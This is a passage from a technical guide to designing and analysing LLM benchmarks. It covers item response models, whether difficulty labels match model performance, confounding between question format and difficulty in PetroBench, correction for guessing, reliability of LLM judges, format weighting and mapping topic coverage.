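The advantage is smaller when every model answers every item. The one-parameter model then ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates, because the estimate of b depends only on how many correct answers the item received, but it spaces them differently. For models of equal ability, raising the failure rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to b, while raising it from 89% to 99% adds 2.5.

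A two-parameter model takes into account which language models succeeded. It multiplies (θ − b) by a discrimination value, a, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. An item that strong and weak language models answer equally well has a discrimination near zero, which is often a sign that something other than ability decides the answer.

On multiple-choice items, even a very weak model will sometimes guess correctly. Analysts can allow for this by adding a minimum success rate, c:

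P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

With four options, the guessing term c might be 0.25. A model with an ability of 0 would then answer an item of difficulty 2 correctly 34% of the time, instead of 12%. An analyst who left out c would estimate the item's difficulty at about 0.7 rather than 2. In a benchmark that mixes formats, this error makes closed items seem easier than open items that require the same ability. Estimating c separately for each item requires many answers from weak models, so in a small study it is usually safer to fix it at one divided by the number of options.

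### How the result depends on the models

An item's estimated difficulty depends on which models are in the sample, and a long list of models may be less varied than it seems. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses answers from 1,000 entries on a public leaderboard, which cover 869 distinct models but only 50 combinations of model family and size.

Running one model many times gives a better estimate of how often that model answers an item correctly, but it can't replace testing different models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that repeated runs do not add independent respondents. For example, a model that has learned a wrong fact may make the same mistake in every run.

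The range of ability among the tested models also affects how finely items can be ranked by difficulty. On IndiaFinBench, all 12 models answered 143 items correctly and all 12 failed another five. These results show that the first group is easy for these models and the second hard, but they cannot be used to rank the items within either group. Adding weaker models would distinguish between some of the 143 easy items, and adding stronger models might distinguish between the five hard ones.

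Difficulty estimates based on some models' answers can still carry over to new models. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the answers of thousands of models to estimate item difficulties on six benchmarks, and divided each benchmark into ten groups from easiest to hardest. When they tested Qwen3 models, which they had not used for the estimates, accuracy fell consistently from the easier groups to the harder ones.

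### Labels and estimated difficulty

Labels agree fairly well with estimated difficulty on MATH-500, which contains 500 mathematics problems that people labelled from level 1 to level 5. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, estimated each problem's difficulty by fitting a two-parameter statistical model to the results of 140 language models. Median difficulty generally rose with the level, both overall and within subjects. Exceptions included level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra. Difficulty also varied more within the higher levels, so a label of 5 predicts a problem's difficulty less precisely than a label of 1.

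Several things might explain why the labels work better here than on IndiaFinBench. A difficult mathematics problem usually requires finding a method and carrying out every step correctly, so each extra step adds a chance of error. On IndiaFinBench, the passage may already give the steps. IndiaFinBench also covers several types of task, which differ greatly in difficulty, and its strict scoring adds errors that have little to do with how hard a question is.

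The two studies also set different standards. Qu and colleagues compare medians over many models, whereas Pall checks whether each model's accuracy falls at every step up in difficulty. A median can rise steadily even when many individual problems have the wrong label. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, though, because IndiaFinBench's labels also show no effect when the 12 models' results are averaged.

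Wider comparisons suggest that good agreement is uncommon. Kordi and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare their estimates with several human measures of difficulty. The correlation is 1 if two measures put the items in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the human measures included expert ratings of easy, medium or hard, Bloom's taxonomy levels and Webb's depth-of-knowledge levels. All the human measures had weak positive correlations with estimated difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, most correlations were close to zero or negative.

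The number of reasoning steps, on which IndiaFinBench bases its labels, was not consistently correlated with estimated difficulty. The correlation was 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but −0.08 on a collection of competition mathematics problems.

For mathematics problems, *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.34 between human difficulty ratings and item response estimates of difficulty based on 35 models. The correlation fell to 0.28 when the estimates came only from Qwen models, another sign that the choice of models matters. Simple error rates agreed with the human ratings about as well as the item response estimates did.

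A weak correlation can occur even when the human labels accurately describe what students find hard, because models may find other things hard.

### Can language models predict what students find hard?

Even if models and people find different items hard, a language model could still be a useful labeller if it could predict how hard people find each item. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, using items with difficulty values from real test-takers. The items came from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admissions test. Li and colleagues gave more than 20 models the questions with the correct answers and asked them to estimate how hard each item was.

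The average rank correlation between the difficulty models predicted and the actual difficulty for students was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on the medical exam to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. More capable models did not always predict better. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 averaged 0.34. The models agreed with one another more than with the students' results, so agreement between several models is not good evidence that a label is right.

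Li and colleagues also had the models answer the questions and estimated each question's difficulty from the results. They conclude that these estimates matched human difficulty even less well than the models' predictions did. But the average match was almost identical, about 0.28 for both, although the best individual models predicted difficulty better than that.

The gap between what people and models find hard is clearest on the medical exam. Of the third of items that people found hardest, 70.4% were each solved by over 90% of the models. A designer could correctly label these items advanced for medical students, but they would do little to separate one model from another.

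Newer models are somewhat better at predicting how hard people find exam items. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) tested 12 models on 201 items from the same medical exam and 158 from the certifying exam for physician assistants in the US. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached rank correlations of 0.44 on the medical exam and 0.49 on the physician assistant exam. In Li and colleagues' study, the highest correlation for the medical exam was 0.36, from GPT-5, on a larger set of items.

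A model that ranks items reasonably well may still put too many of them at one level. Xiong and colleagues asked for ratings on a percentile scale from 0 to 100, where the average should be about 50. GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings for the medical exam averaged 19 and never exceeded 68, so a designer who divided the scale into equal thirds would find almost no advanced items. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) found that models also underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from ENEM, a national exam in Brazil. On *QuantumBench*, though, a model's ratings were higher than the experts', so designers cannot apply the same correction to all models' labels.

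Xiong and colleagues also tried to improve the ratings with better criteria. They showed Claude Opus 5 hundreds of items with their real difficulties and had it write a guide to what makes items hard. With the guide, the models used more of the scale, and most of the commercial models agreed better with the real difficulty bands. But all five commercial models ranked the items less well with the guide than without it on both exams, though sometimes only slightly.

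The guides may be more useful as a source of ideas about difficulty. According to them, items tend to be easy when all the clues point to one answer, and hard when a prominent clue supports a wrong answer or several options are defensible. Some very short items are hard because they depend on an obscure fact. One asks which condition rules out a copper contraceptive coil. The answer is Wilson disease, and a student who has not learned this is unlikely to work it out from the case description. The guides gave little weight to question length, and one warned against judging difficulty by the apparent number of reasoning steps. Designers could test these ideas on their own items before adding them to labelling criteria.

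### A pilot check for a new benchmark

Designers can test their labels with a small pilot study before publishing a balance table. The pilot needs models that vary in strength. Sun and colleagues sorted models by their position on a public leaderboard, divided the list into roughly equal intervals and took one model from each, plus a few extra from the top and bottom. The resulting 12 models had between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They tried each item up to 32 times per model, then repeated the analysis leaving out one model at a time. The results suggested that 12 models were enough for stable difficulty estimates. A designer with fewer models, or several from the same family, should run the same check before relying on the estimates.

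The second step is to calculate accuracy at each level, both for individual models and on average. The third is to calculate a rank correlation between the labels and the items' failure rates. The two calculations can give different impressions, as in this made-up example with six items and 12 models:

| Item | Label | Models that failed | Rank by label | Rank by failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Basic | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
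| B | Basic | 6 | 1.5 | 5 |
| C | Intermediate | 3 | 3.5 | 2 |
| D | Intermediate | 5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| E | Advanced | 4 | 5.5 | 3 |
| F | Advanced | 10 | 5.5 | 6 |

Items with the same label share the average of the ranks they occupy, so A and B both have rank 1.5. Average accuracy falls as intended, from 71% on basic items to 67% on intermediate and 42% on advanced. But the rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the last two columns, is only 0.36, and most of the fall in accuracy comes from item F. Even perfect labels would reach only 0.96 here, because three levels cannot distinguish six items.

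A real pilot needs many more items. In the Canadian exam, even 203 items left the correlation uncertain, with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.25. Designers should also repeat the calculation within each topic and question format. If most advanced items are multiple choice, lucky guesses could hide a real difference in difficulty.

The fourth step is to inspect the items that contradict their labels, such as B and E in the example. A basic item that many models fail may be harder than the expert thought, or it may be faulty. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, provides a good example of this kind of review. Seventeen experts reviewed the 20 multiple-choice items that the fewest models answered correctly, mixed at random with 20 that every model answered correctly to avoid biasing the reviewers. They recommended revising or removing 16 of the 20 hardest items and five of the 20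 easiest. They often blamed ambiguous wording, unclear superlatives such as "least important", or more than one defensible answer, rather than the depth of knowledge required.

An item labeled advanced that nearly every model answers correctly is also worth checking. The wording may give the answer away, or the question may have been in the models' training data. The item may also be sound but cover a topic that takes people years to learn and that models handle well. In that case the label still correctly describes the expertise required, and the designer should state that this is what the label means.

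When pilot results contradict a difficulty label, it is better to change the label only if an expert can give a reason from the item itself. Changing every contradicted label would automatically improve agreement, but the labels would then mostly record how the pilot models performed. It is also better to correct faulty items and publish each item's failure rate next to its label. A fair test of the revised labels would need models that took no part in the pilot.

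## Question formats across the difficulty levels

An item's format affects its difficulty. Most people find it easier to recognise the right answer among four options than to produce it, and someone who doesn't know the subject can still guess. If a benchmark's advanced items mostly use one format and its basic items another, comparing scores across levels also compares the formats.

*PetroBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a petroleum engineering benchmark with 1,200 items, 300 in each of four formats. The closed formats are multiple choice and true/false, and the open ones are term definitions and short answers. Each format covers drilling, production engineering (bringing oil and gas up the well) and reservoir engineering (how fluids move through the rock), with 100 items on each. The questions came from university exams, textbooks, online documents and professional qualification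 exams.

A language model labelled each item basic, intermediate or advanced, based on the depth of knowledge, conceptual complexity and reasoning it required. People then checked a sample. Wang and colleagues report that the labels were highly consistent with expert judgment, but they give no sample size or measure of agreement.

Formats and disciplines are exactly even, but the difficulty levels are spread very unevenly across the formats. The last column of the table gives the average score of the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested.

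| Format | Basic or intermediate items | Advanced items | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 298 | 2 | 48.5% |
| True/false | 294 | 6 | 67.0% |
| Term definition | 243 | 57 | 76.3% |
| Short answer | 257 | 43 | 77.6% |
| Total | 1,092 | 108 | 67.3% |

Wang and colleagues see this distribution as a strength. They think the closed items measure basic knowledge reliably and the open items add enough harder material to separate stronger models. They conclude that the distribution provides "a robust basis for hierarchical analysis of model performance", meaning comparison of models at each difficulty level.

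The counts do not support this conclusion for the advanced level. Of the 600 closed items, 8 are advanced (1.3%), compared with 100 of the 600 open items (16.7%). Open items therefore make up 93% of the advanced level but 46% of the rest of the benchmark. A model's score on advanced items mostly measures how well it writes definitions and explanations.

The phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no properties, can summarise how closely format and level go together. It is 0 if advanced items are equally common in open and closed formats. For *PetroBench* it is

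φ = (100 × 592 − 8 × 500) / √(600 × 600 × 108 × 1,092) ≈ 0.27

The phi correlation of 0.27 is close to the highest value possible here, although it looks mild. Half the items are open and only 9% are advanced, so phi would be 0.31 even if every advanced item were open. Designers who report phi should therefore publish the counts with it.

### Separating format from difficulty

Difficulty and format are confounded because the advanced level contains more open items, so a difference in scores between levels could come from either. The average scores in the table show how large the effect of format could be. If difficulty had no effect and the models scored the average for the format on every item, they would average 75.8% on the advanced items and 66.5% on the others. The advanced level would look nine points easier only because of its larger share of open items. The same imbalance could hide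 a real drop in performance on advanced items.

Wang and colleagues break their results down by format and discipline, but not by difficulty level, so none of their published scores has this problem. It would affect anyone who followed their suggestion to compare models on the advanced items.

The remedy is to give every level the same mix of formats. For *PetroBench*'s 108 advanced items, that would mean 27 in each format, matching the even split in the benchmark as a whole. Any advantage that models get from open formats would then raise their scores equally at every level, and would cancel out when one level's score is subtracted from another's. To do this while keeping 300 items in each format, the designers would have to replace 25 easier multiple-choice items and 21 easier true/false items with advanced ones, and 30 advanced definitions and 16 advanced short answers with easier ones.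 They would have to choose these swaps so that the basic and intermediate levels also have an even mix of formats.

If the counts are uneven but no cell is very small, an analyst can get the same benefit from a calculation. Let s(f, basic) and s(f, advanced) be a model's average scores at two levels in format f, and let v(f) be a weight for that format, such as a quarter. The fall in performance from basic to advanced is then

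D = Σ v(f) × [s(f, basic) − s(f, advanced)]

Each term compares items in the same format, so differences between formats do not affect D. The calculation cannot fix the current version of *PetroBench*, which has only two advanced multiple-choice items, so a model can score only 0, 50 or 100% on them.

The strictest form of crossing puts the same question in every format. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) does this with reasoning problems, which five models answered as short-answer, multiple-choice and true/false questions. Because the problems are the same, researchers can compare each model's results in pairs, and differences in content cannot explain differences between formats.

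However, some advanced questions do not fit a closed format. Chen and colleagues left the two highest levels of Bloom's taxonomy out of their multiple-choice items for this reason. A designer could also argue that advanced items should be open because advanced work in petroleum engineering mostly consists of explaining and justifying. That is a good reason to write more open items, but difficulty would still be confounded with format. It is then better to compare levels only within the open formats, and to state that the closed items test basic and intermediate knowledge.

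An extra check that Wang and colleagues applied to closed items may have contributed to the imbalance. Experts reviewed any closed item that several models consistently got wrong, and if they removed some, they may have removed difficult items along with faulty ones. They cannot have removed most of the difficult items, though, since the models still averaged under 50% on multiple choice.

The question format may also have affected the difficulty labels. The model labelled 80% of the definitions intermediate or advanced, but only 48% of the short answers. Yet definitions usually test recall, while Wang and colleagues class more than half of the short answers as analysis, calculation or the assessment of engineering solutions. The model may have rated questions as harder because they contained unfamiliar terms. Asking it to label the same question in two formats would show whether the format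 alone changes the label.

### Comparing scores on different scales

Multiple choice has the lowest scores of any format in *PetroBench*, even though it has the fewest advanced items and should be the easiest according to the difficulty labels. This mismatch does not show that the labels are wrong, because the open and closed formats have different scoring scales.

A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, while a short answer gets up to ten points, with 40% of the weight on accuracy, 25% on conciseness, 15% on logical coherence and 15% on relevance. These weights add up to 95%, so a perfect answer would get 9.5 under the published formula. An answer with no points for accuracy could still get 5.5 on the other three criteria. But an answer that violates physical laws or makes a critical error in units or dimensions can get no more than two points. For definitions, accuracy has a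 weight of only 25%.

Two language models, Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and GPT-5.2, graded the open answers, and Wang and colleagues averaged their scores. If the two differed by more than one point, an expert reviewed the answer. The judges also graded the human-written reference answers on the same scale, which makes it possible to check the grading. The reference answers averaged 6.47 on the short-answer items, lower than all eight models. On definitions they averaged 6.78, lower than six of the eight. (Wang and colleagues state that every model beat the reference answers on open formats, but their own results for definitions put GPT-5.4 at 6.74 and Doubao-Seed at 6.75.)

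On short answers, the models averaged 78% and the reference answers 65%. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the judges giving the models credit for their reasoning, since the reference answers contained only conclusions. They also acknowledge that language models may give higher scores to long, well-organised and fluent answers. Under either explanation, 78% is not the proportion of short answers that were correct. The reference answers score 100% on the closed formats by definition, but only 65% on short answers, so comparing the models' 78% with their 48% on multiple choice cannot show which format is harder.

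A judge that only has to decide whether an answer is right can still accept too many answers. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka et al., 2026) compared a language model's decisions with those of medical experts on 743 open answers. The experts accepted 220 answers (30%) and the model accepted 270 (36%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 between them. Replacing the experts with the model would have raised the measured accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

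### One discipline, two formats

Scores on closed formats are easier to compare, because every answer is right or wrong. But even between the two closed formats, the hardest discipline in *PetroBench* changes. These averages come from adding up the published results for the eight models:

| Discipline | Multiple choice | True/false |
|---|---|---|
| Production engineering | 55.1% | 66.6% |
| Reservoir engineering | 54.3% | 63.0% |
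| Drilling | 38.3% | 71.3% |

Drilling is by far the hardest discipline on multiple choice and the easiest on true/false. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models did poorly on the multiple-choice items because their training data contained too few details such as tool parameters and industry codes. But a lack of drilling knowledge should also lower true/false scores. The two sets of items may cover different parts of drilling, or the multiple-choice items may have especially tempting wrong options. The true/false scores could also be high because most of the drilling statements have the same answer and the models tend to choose it.

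Grok-4.2's score on the drilling multiple-choice items suggests that the items should be inspected. The model answered only 11 of the 100 correctly. If each item has four options, random guessing would get about 25 right, and the probability of getting 11 or fewer is less than one in a thousand. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to excessive reasoning that led the model away from simple facts. Errors in the answer key, or in how the software read the model's answers, could also push a score below chance.

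The published tables need checking too. GPT-5.4's multiple-choice results are 54, 57 and 30, which add up to 141, but the stated total is 125. Gemini-3-Pro's results add up to 188, but the stated total is 187. If 141 is correct, GPT-5.4 moves from seventh to fifth place on multiple choice, and the average lead of the four Chinese models over the four international ones falls from the 3.6 percentage points given in the abstract to about 2.3.

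The text also gives multiple-choice averages of 52.5% for production engineering and 49.25% for reservoir engineering, several points below the averages from the table. The error in GPT-5.4's row is too small to explain both differences. Drilling is still the hardest discipline on multiple choice when GPT-5.4 is excluded, so that finding does not depend on which of the model's totals is right.

### Correcting for guessing

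Scores on the two closed formats are not directly comparable either, because the chance of guessing correctly is different. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the items and guesses at random among k options on the rest. Its expected score p is

p = K + (1 − K) / k

Solving for K gives the standard correction for guessing:

K = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A model that can answer half the questions and guesses at random on the rest would score 75% on true/false questions, 62.5% on multiple choice with four options, and 50% on open questions, where a guess has no realistic chance of being right. Correcting for guessing makes all three scores 50%.

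In *PetroBench*, the correction for guessing lowers the average true/false score from 67.0% to 33.9% and the multiple-choice average from 48.5% to 31.3%, assuming four options. The gap between the two formats shrinks from more than 18 points to less than three, which suggests that the better odds of guessing correctly on true/false questions could account for most of it. Wang and colleagues argue instead that the models were not simply relying on better odds, because the uncorrected gap was smaller than expected.

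Guessing also makes models look more alike. The best and worst models are 13 points apart on true/false and 37 points apart on multiple choice. After the correction, the gaps are 27 and 50 points. Multiple choice still separates the models better, but part of its apparent advantage came from the lower guessing rate.

Guessing also narrows the score gap between difficulty levels. Suppose a model knows 80% of basic answers and 20% of advanced ones, and guesses at random on the rest. On open items, its score would fall by 60 points from basic to advanced. With four options it would fall by 45 points, from 85% to 40%, and on true/false items by 30 points, from 90% to 60%.

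The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options. A model that can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, so the formula overestimates how much it knows. A model that is misled by a plausible wrong option does worse than chance. The formula gives −19% for Grok-4.2's drilling result, which is impossible for a share of known answers.

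The options may also reveal more than the formula assumes. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where random guessing gets 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question and where guessing gets about 10%. A language model wrote many of the extra options in MMLU-Pro, which may have made the wrong answers easier to recognise. The options therefore contain clues to the answer, but models that can also see the question may not all use them.

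A higher guessing rate does not always make a format easier. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models on Scrum, a method of managing software projects. The models averaged about 94% on multiple-choice questions with one correct answer and 87.5% on true/false questions, and correcting for guessing would widen the gap. However, each format had its own set of only 32 questions, so a few tricky true/false statements could explain the result.

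Designers can also remove the difference in guessing rates before testing models. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark made from law exams, groups true/false statements into multiple-choice questions. Questions with the same number of options have the same chance score, which makes their results easier to combine.

### The same questions with and without options

The best evidence on how much format changes scores comes from studies that keep the questions the same. Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of *GPQA*, with and without answer options. People first selected the questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. When the models answered in their own words, another language model checked whether each response matched the reference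 answer.

On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by over 20% across the models when the options were removed, and the best model scored 60% without them. Guessing probably explains only part of this drop, since a model that can answer 60% of the questions unaided and guesses among four options on the rest would score 70%. The options can also help a model notice a mistake. Chandak and colleagues found that models often solved a multiple-choice question as if it were open-ended, then tried again if their answer was not among the options.

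The change of format also altered the ranking. Some commercial chat models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up when they had to write their own answers, while some openly available models moved down. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their exact positions matter less now than the change in order.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, made a broader comparison with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They measured how much the options helped beyond guessing. If a model's accuracy is A_open without options and A_closed with k options, their measure can be written as

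E = A_closed − [A_open + (1 − A_open) / k]

The part in square brackets is the score the model would get by correctly answering the questions it gets right in the open format and guessing the rest. For example, a model with 50% accuracy on open questions should reach 62.5% with four options. If it reaches 75%, E is 12.5 points.

Whether models reasoned before or after seeing the options made a large difference. When they had to reason first, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their free-text scores. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score significantly higher than they did in free text. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably remove this advantage. Benchmark papers should therefore report when the model saw the options as well as how many there were.

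Even small changes to a closed format can change scores substantially. Lasik and colleagues altered multiple-choice questions from Polish medical exams in several ways. Some versions required models to select every correct statement, with no partial credit. Others replaced the right answer with "None of the answers is correct". The strongest of the 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 77.3% on the original questions and 47.0% on the altered ones.

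That drop occurs partly because picking every correct statement requires more knowledge than choosing one option, and partly because the answer is harder to guess. With four statements there are 15 possible answers, so a random guess succeeds about 7% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary question with five options. The replacement questions have a different weakness, because "none" is always the right answer. One medical model, MediPhi-Instruct, scored higher on the altered Polish questions, and Lasik and colleagues traced the gain to the model's tendency to choose that option. Raman and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the correct answer in only one out of every k questions and a wrong option in the others, so a model that always chose "none" would do no better than chance.

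Converting a whole benchmark to open questions can upset its balance of topics. Many multiple-choice questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make sense only with their options. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of their questions for this reason, and science and mathematics made up a larger share of those that remained. Designers who convert a benchmark should recount the topics afterwards.

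Open questions also need a reliable way of grading. Chandak and colleagues had a model with 1.7 billion parameters grade answers to mathematics problems by matching them to a reference answer. Its agreement with the true grades was 0.97 on Scott's pi, a measure similar to kappa. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached only 0.72 when it judged the answers without a reference. Matching works well for questions with one short answer. It is less suitable for the explanations in *PetroBench*, which can be correct in several ways and may need to be graded against a list of points a good answer should contain.

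### How format weights decide the ranking

Because models do better in some formats than others, the weight of each format can decide which model comes first. *PetroBench* gives the four format scores equal weight, so open and closed formats each count for half. The table compares the top three models when the open formats count for 30, 50 or 70% of the score. In each case, the two open formats have equal weight, as do the two closed ones.

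| Weight of open formats | Gemini-3-Pro | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude-Opus-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 71.6% | 71.3% | 68.5% |
| 50% | 73.8% | 73.6% | 72.6% |
| 70% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 76.6% |

Gemini-3-Pro leads with equal weights, but Claude-Opus-4.6 leads when the open formats count for 70% of the score. The lead changes at about 63%. A team that wants a model to explain engineering problems could reasonably choose a weight above or below that, and the weight would determine which model it picks. The team would also have to trust the judges' scores, because Claude-Opus-4.6's lead comes from the open formats, which the judges score.

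Even with equal weights, multiple choice affects the ranking much more than short answers do, because the best and worst models are 37 points apart on multiple choice and only 11 points apart on short answers. Grok-4.2 tied for first place on short answers but came last overall, mainly because it scored 28% on multiple choice. Correcting for guessing widens the differences between scores on closed questions, which gives those questions even more influence. If each question has four options, the correction raises Gemini-3-Pro's lead over Claude-Opus-4.6 from 1.2 points to 2.9 under equal weights.

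An analyst could give the formats equal influence by dividing each score by the spread of the models' scores in that format. The result would then depend on which models were compared, so adding one very weak model could change the order of the others. It is simpler to publish each format's score separately and show how the ranking changes under a few plausible weights.

### Choosing a format mix in advance

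*SciPredict*, the benchmark on predicting experimental results, mixes three question formats to test different abilities. The multiple-choice items test whether a model can pick the correct outcome from plausible alternatives, the free-form items require an explanation of the expected result, and the numerical items require a quantity. The scoring is also more consistent than in *PetroBench*. Every answer is scored as right or wrong, although a language model judges the free-form answers, using criteria written by experts. For numerical answers, experts set an acceptable range.

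Accuracy was generally highest on multiple choice and lowest on numerical items. The formats covered different experiments, so the designers rewrote the multiple-choice items as free-form questions and retested the models. Accuracy dropped in nearly every model family, which shows that format affected accuracy. The size of the drop varied, so a different mix of formats would also change the differences between models.

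The mix of question formats has a large effect on the overall scores, which ranged from 14 to 26% for the models. Multiple-choice items make up 40% of the benchmark and have three or four options each, so a model that guessed on all of them and got everything else wrong would score about 10 to 13%. Guessing could therefore account for much of a score near the bottom of the range. Human experts scored about 20% on the same mix, with the same opportunity to guess.

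Fixing the overall share of each question format does not ensure that every difficulty level has the same mix. A benchmark could be 40% multiple choice and still have no advanced multiple-choice questions. The experts who took *SciPredict* also rated each question's difficulty, so counting the formats at each rating would show whether the mix differs between levels. Designers of a new benchmark can prevent this by setting the number of questions for each combination of format and level in the blueprint.

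## Mapping which sub-disciplines the questions cover

To find out whether a benchmark leaves out part of its subject, a designer needs a list of topics made independently of the questions. The designer assigns each question to one or more topics, counts the questions for each topic, and looks for topics that have none. The result depends on the list, who assigns the topics, and how the questions are counted.

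### Choosing a list of topics

An official classification can supply such a list. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, describe KINA, a benchmark of 899 items on academic knowledge. They refined the Classification of Instructional Programs, the US government's list of fields of study, into 12 disciplines, 70 fields and 261 subfields. For a single subject, a syllabus is usually more detailed. Schroeder and colleagues, for example, used a science curriculum framework. If the scores are meant to reflect performance in professional work, a survey of what practitioners do is a closer match. Developers of licensing and employment exams often choose topics this way, from a job analysis, as Traynor (2014) notes in *Examining Alignment Indices' Validity as Measures of Test Content Representativeness*.

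As with the science framework, the weights depend on how the list divides the subject. Engineering makes up 34% of KINA's items, science 22%, and law 7%. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to engineering and science having more sub-branches.

A topic list drawn from a benchmark's own items cannot reveal gaps, because every topic on it has at least one item. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* reports 811 unique topics for its 505 questions, but the count could be just as high if the questions ignored a whole branch of the subject. A chart of the most frequent topics has the same weakness. If a chemistry benchmark has no items on electrochemistry, the topic will not appear on the chart, and readers will notice only if they happen to think of it. Counting the items against a syllabus that includes electrochemistry would show that the topic has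 none.

Outside lists also have gaps, especially in fast-moving subjects, so designers should count the items that match nothing on the list. Forte (2017), in *Evaluating Alignment in Large-Scale Standards-Based Assessment Systems*, recommends reporting the proportion of items that match some part of the curriculum. If 67% of items match, either the remaining third are off the subject or the list is too narrow, and someone has to read those items to find out which.

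### Assigning topics to items

The quickest way to assign topics is to copy them from the source, for example by labelling every question from an optics course "optics". Minami and colleagues found that courses often include questions from neighbouring fields, so they relabelled each *QuantumBench* question by its content. The table compares the two sets of counts. Its first column gives the total number of questions from each field's courses.

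| Field | Items by course | Items by content |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum mechanics | 135 | 212 |
| Optics | 171 | 157 |
| Quantum field theory | 110 | 107 |
| Quantum chemistry | 95 | 86 |
| Quantum computation | 62 | 60 |
| Photonics | 118 | 57 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 37 |
| String theory | 40 | 33 |
| Nuclear physics | 38 | 18 |

At least 114 of the 769 items, or about 15%, changed field when classified by content instead of course title. (The published counts by content add up to 767.) Photonics lost more than half its items, and quantum mechanics went from the second-largest field to the largest. A balance table based on course titles would have shown a noticeably different mix of topics.

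People who read the items may still disagree about the topic. US states have a lot of experience with this because they must show that their school tests match their curricula. They recruit reviewers to read each test item and pick the curriculum objectives it measures. The Florida Department of Education has published six reviewers' choices for a 50-item Grade 5 mathematics test. The curriculum had 34 objectives, grouped into five broad areas such as measurement and algebraic thinking. Agreement between pairs of reviewers was 0.77 for the area but only 0.45 for the objective, where 1 is complete agreement. On one item, the six reviewers' first choices included five different objectives.

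This disagreement matters most when a designer is looking for gaps. On average, a reviewer in Florida found no item for about ten of the 34 objectives, but only three objectives had no item according to all six reviewers. If the designer pools everyone's tags and counts any tagged topic as covered, most of the gaps disappear. It is safer to count a topic as covered only if most reviewers assign the same item to it.

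Webb, Herman and Webb (2006), in *Alignment of mathematics state-level standards and assessments*, found that when they took reviewers' disagreement into account, the tests matched the curriculum less well than earlier analyses had indicated. The relative coverage of the curriculum's parts also changed.

Reviewers can agree much more closely when they work from a short, clear list. In Webb (2006), *Alignment Analysis of Reading Standards and Assessments*, eight experienced reviewers assigned items from Wisconsin reading tests to just 12 objectives in each grade. Agreement on the objective ranged from 0.72 to 0.82. The reviewers discussed any item for which no objective had a majority, but could keep their original choices. They could also assign an item to an area as a whole if it fitted none of that area's objectives, but they never needed to, which suggests that the list had no obvious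 gaps for these items.

It makes sense to publish a benchmark's topic counts at the finest level on which reviewers agree reasonably well. If reviewers often choose different fine topics for the same item, many of the small counts in a table of 200 topics will depend on who did the tagging, even though the table looks more informative than one with 20 broad topics.

### Counting items with several topics

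*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SEE, a benchmark of 1,116 questions about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science. Experts in these fields contributed the questions. Many of the questions cross disciplines, and together they have 2,895 labels from a list of 17 sub-fields, or about 2.6 labels per question.

Han and colleagues' chart of sub-fields shows shares of the 2,895 labels, not of the questions. A sub-field with 10% of the labels has about 290 of them. Each question can have a given label only once, so that sub-field appears in 26% of the questions. A reader who mistakes one share for the other will be wrong by a factor of 2.6.

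A third method is to split each question equally between its topics. Suppose a benchmark has three questions. The first is about organic chemistry, the second combines organic and analytical chemistry, and the third combines both of these with biochemistry. The three methods give these results:

| Topic | Share of labels | Share of questions | Split questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic chemistry | 50% | 100% | 61% |
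| Analytical chemistry | 33% | 67% | 28% |
| Biochemistry | 17% | 33% | 11% |

The share of questions is the easiest to interpret, but the column adds up to 200%, so it cannot be used as weights. The share of labels adds up to 100% but gives the third question three times the influence of the first. Splitting gives every question the same total weight, as an ordinary average score does, so it is the best choice for comparing a benchmark with a target distribution. Its drawback is that it assumes a question's topics are equally important. A designer could relax this assumption by having reviewers mark one topic as primary.

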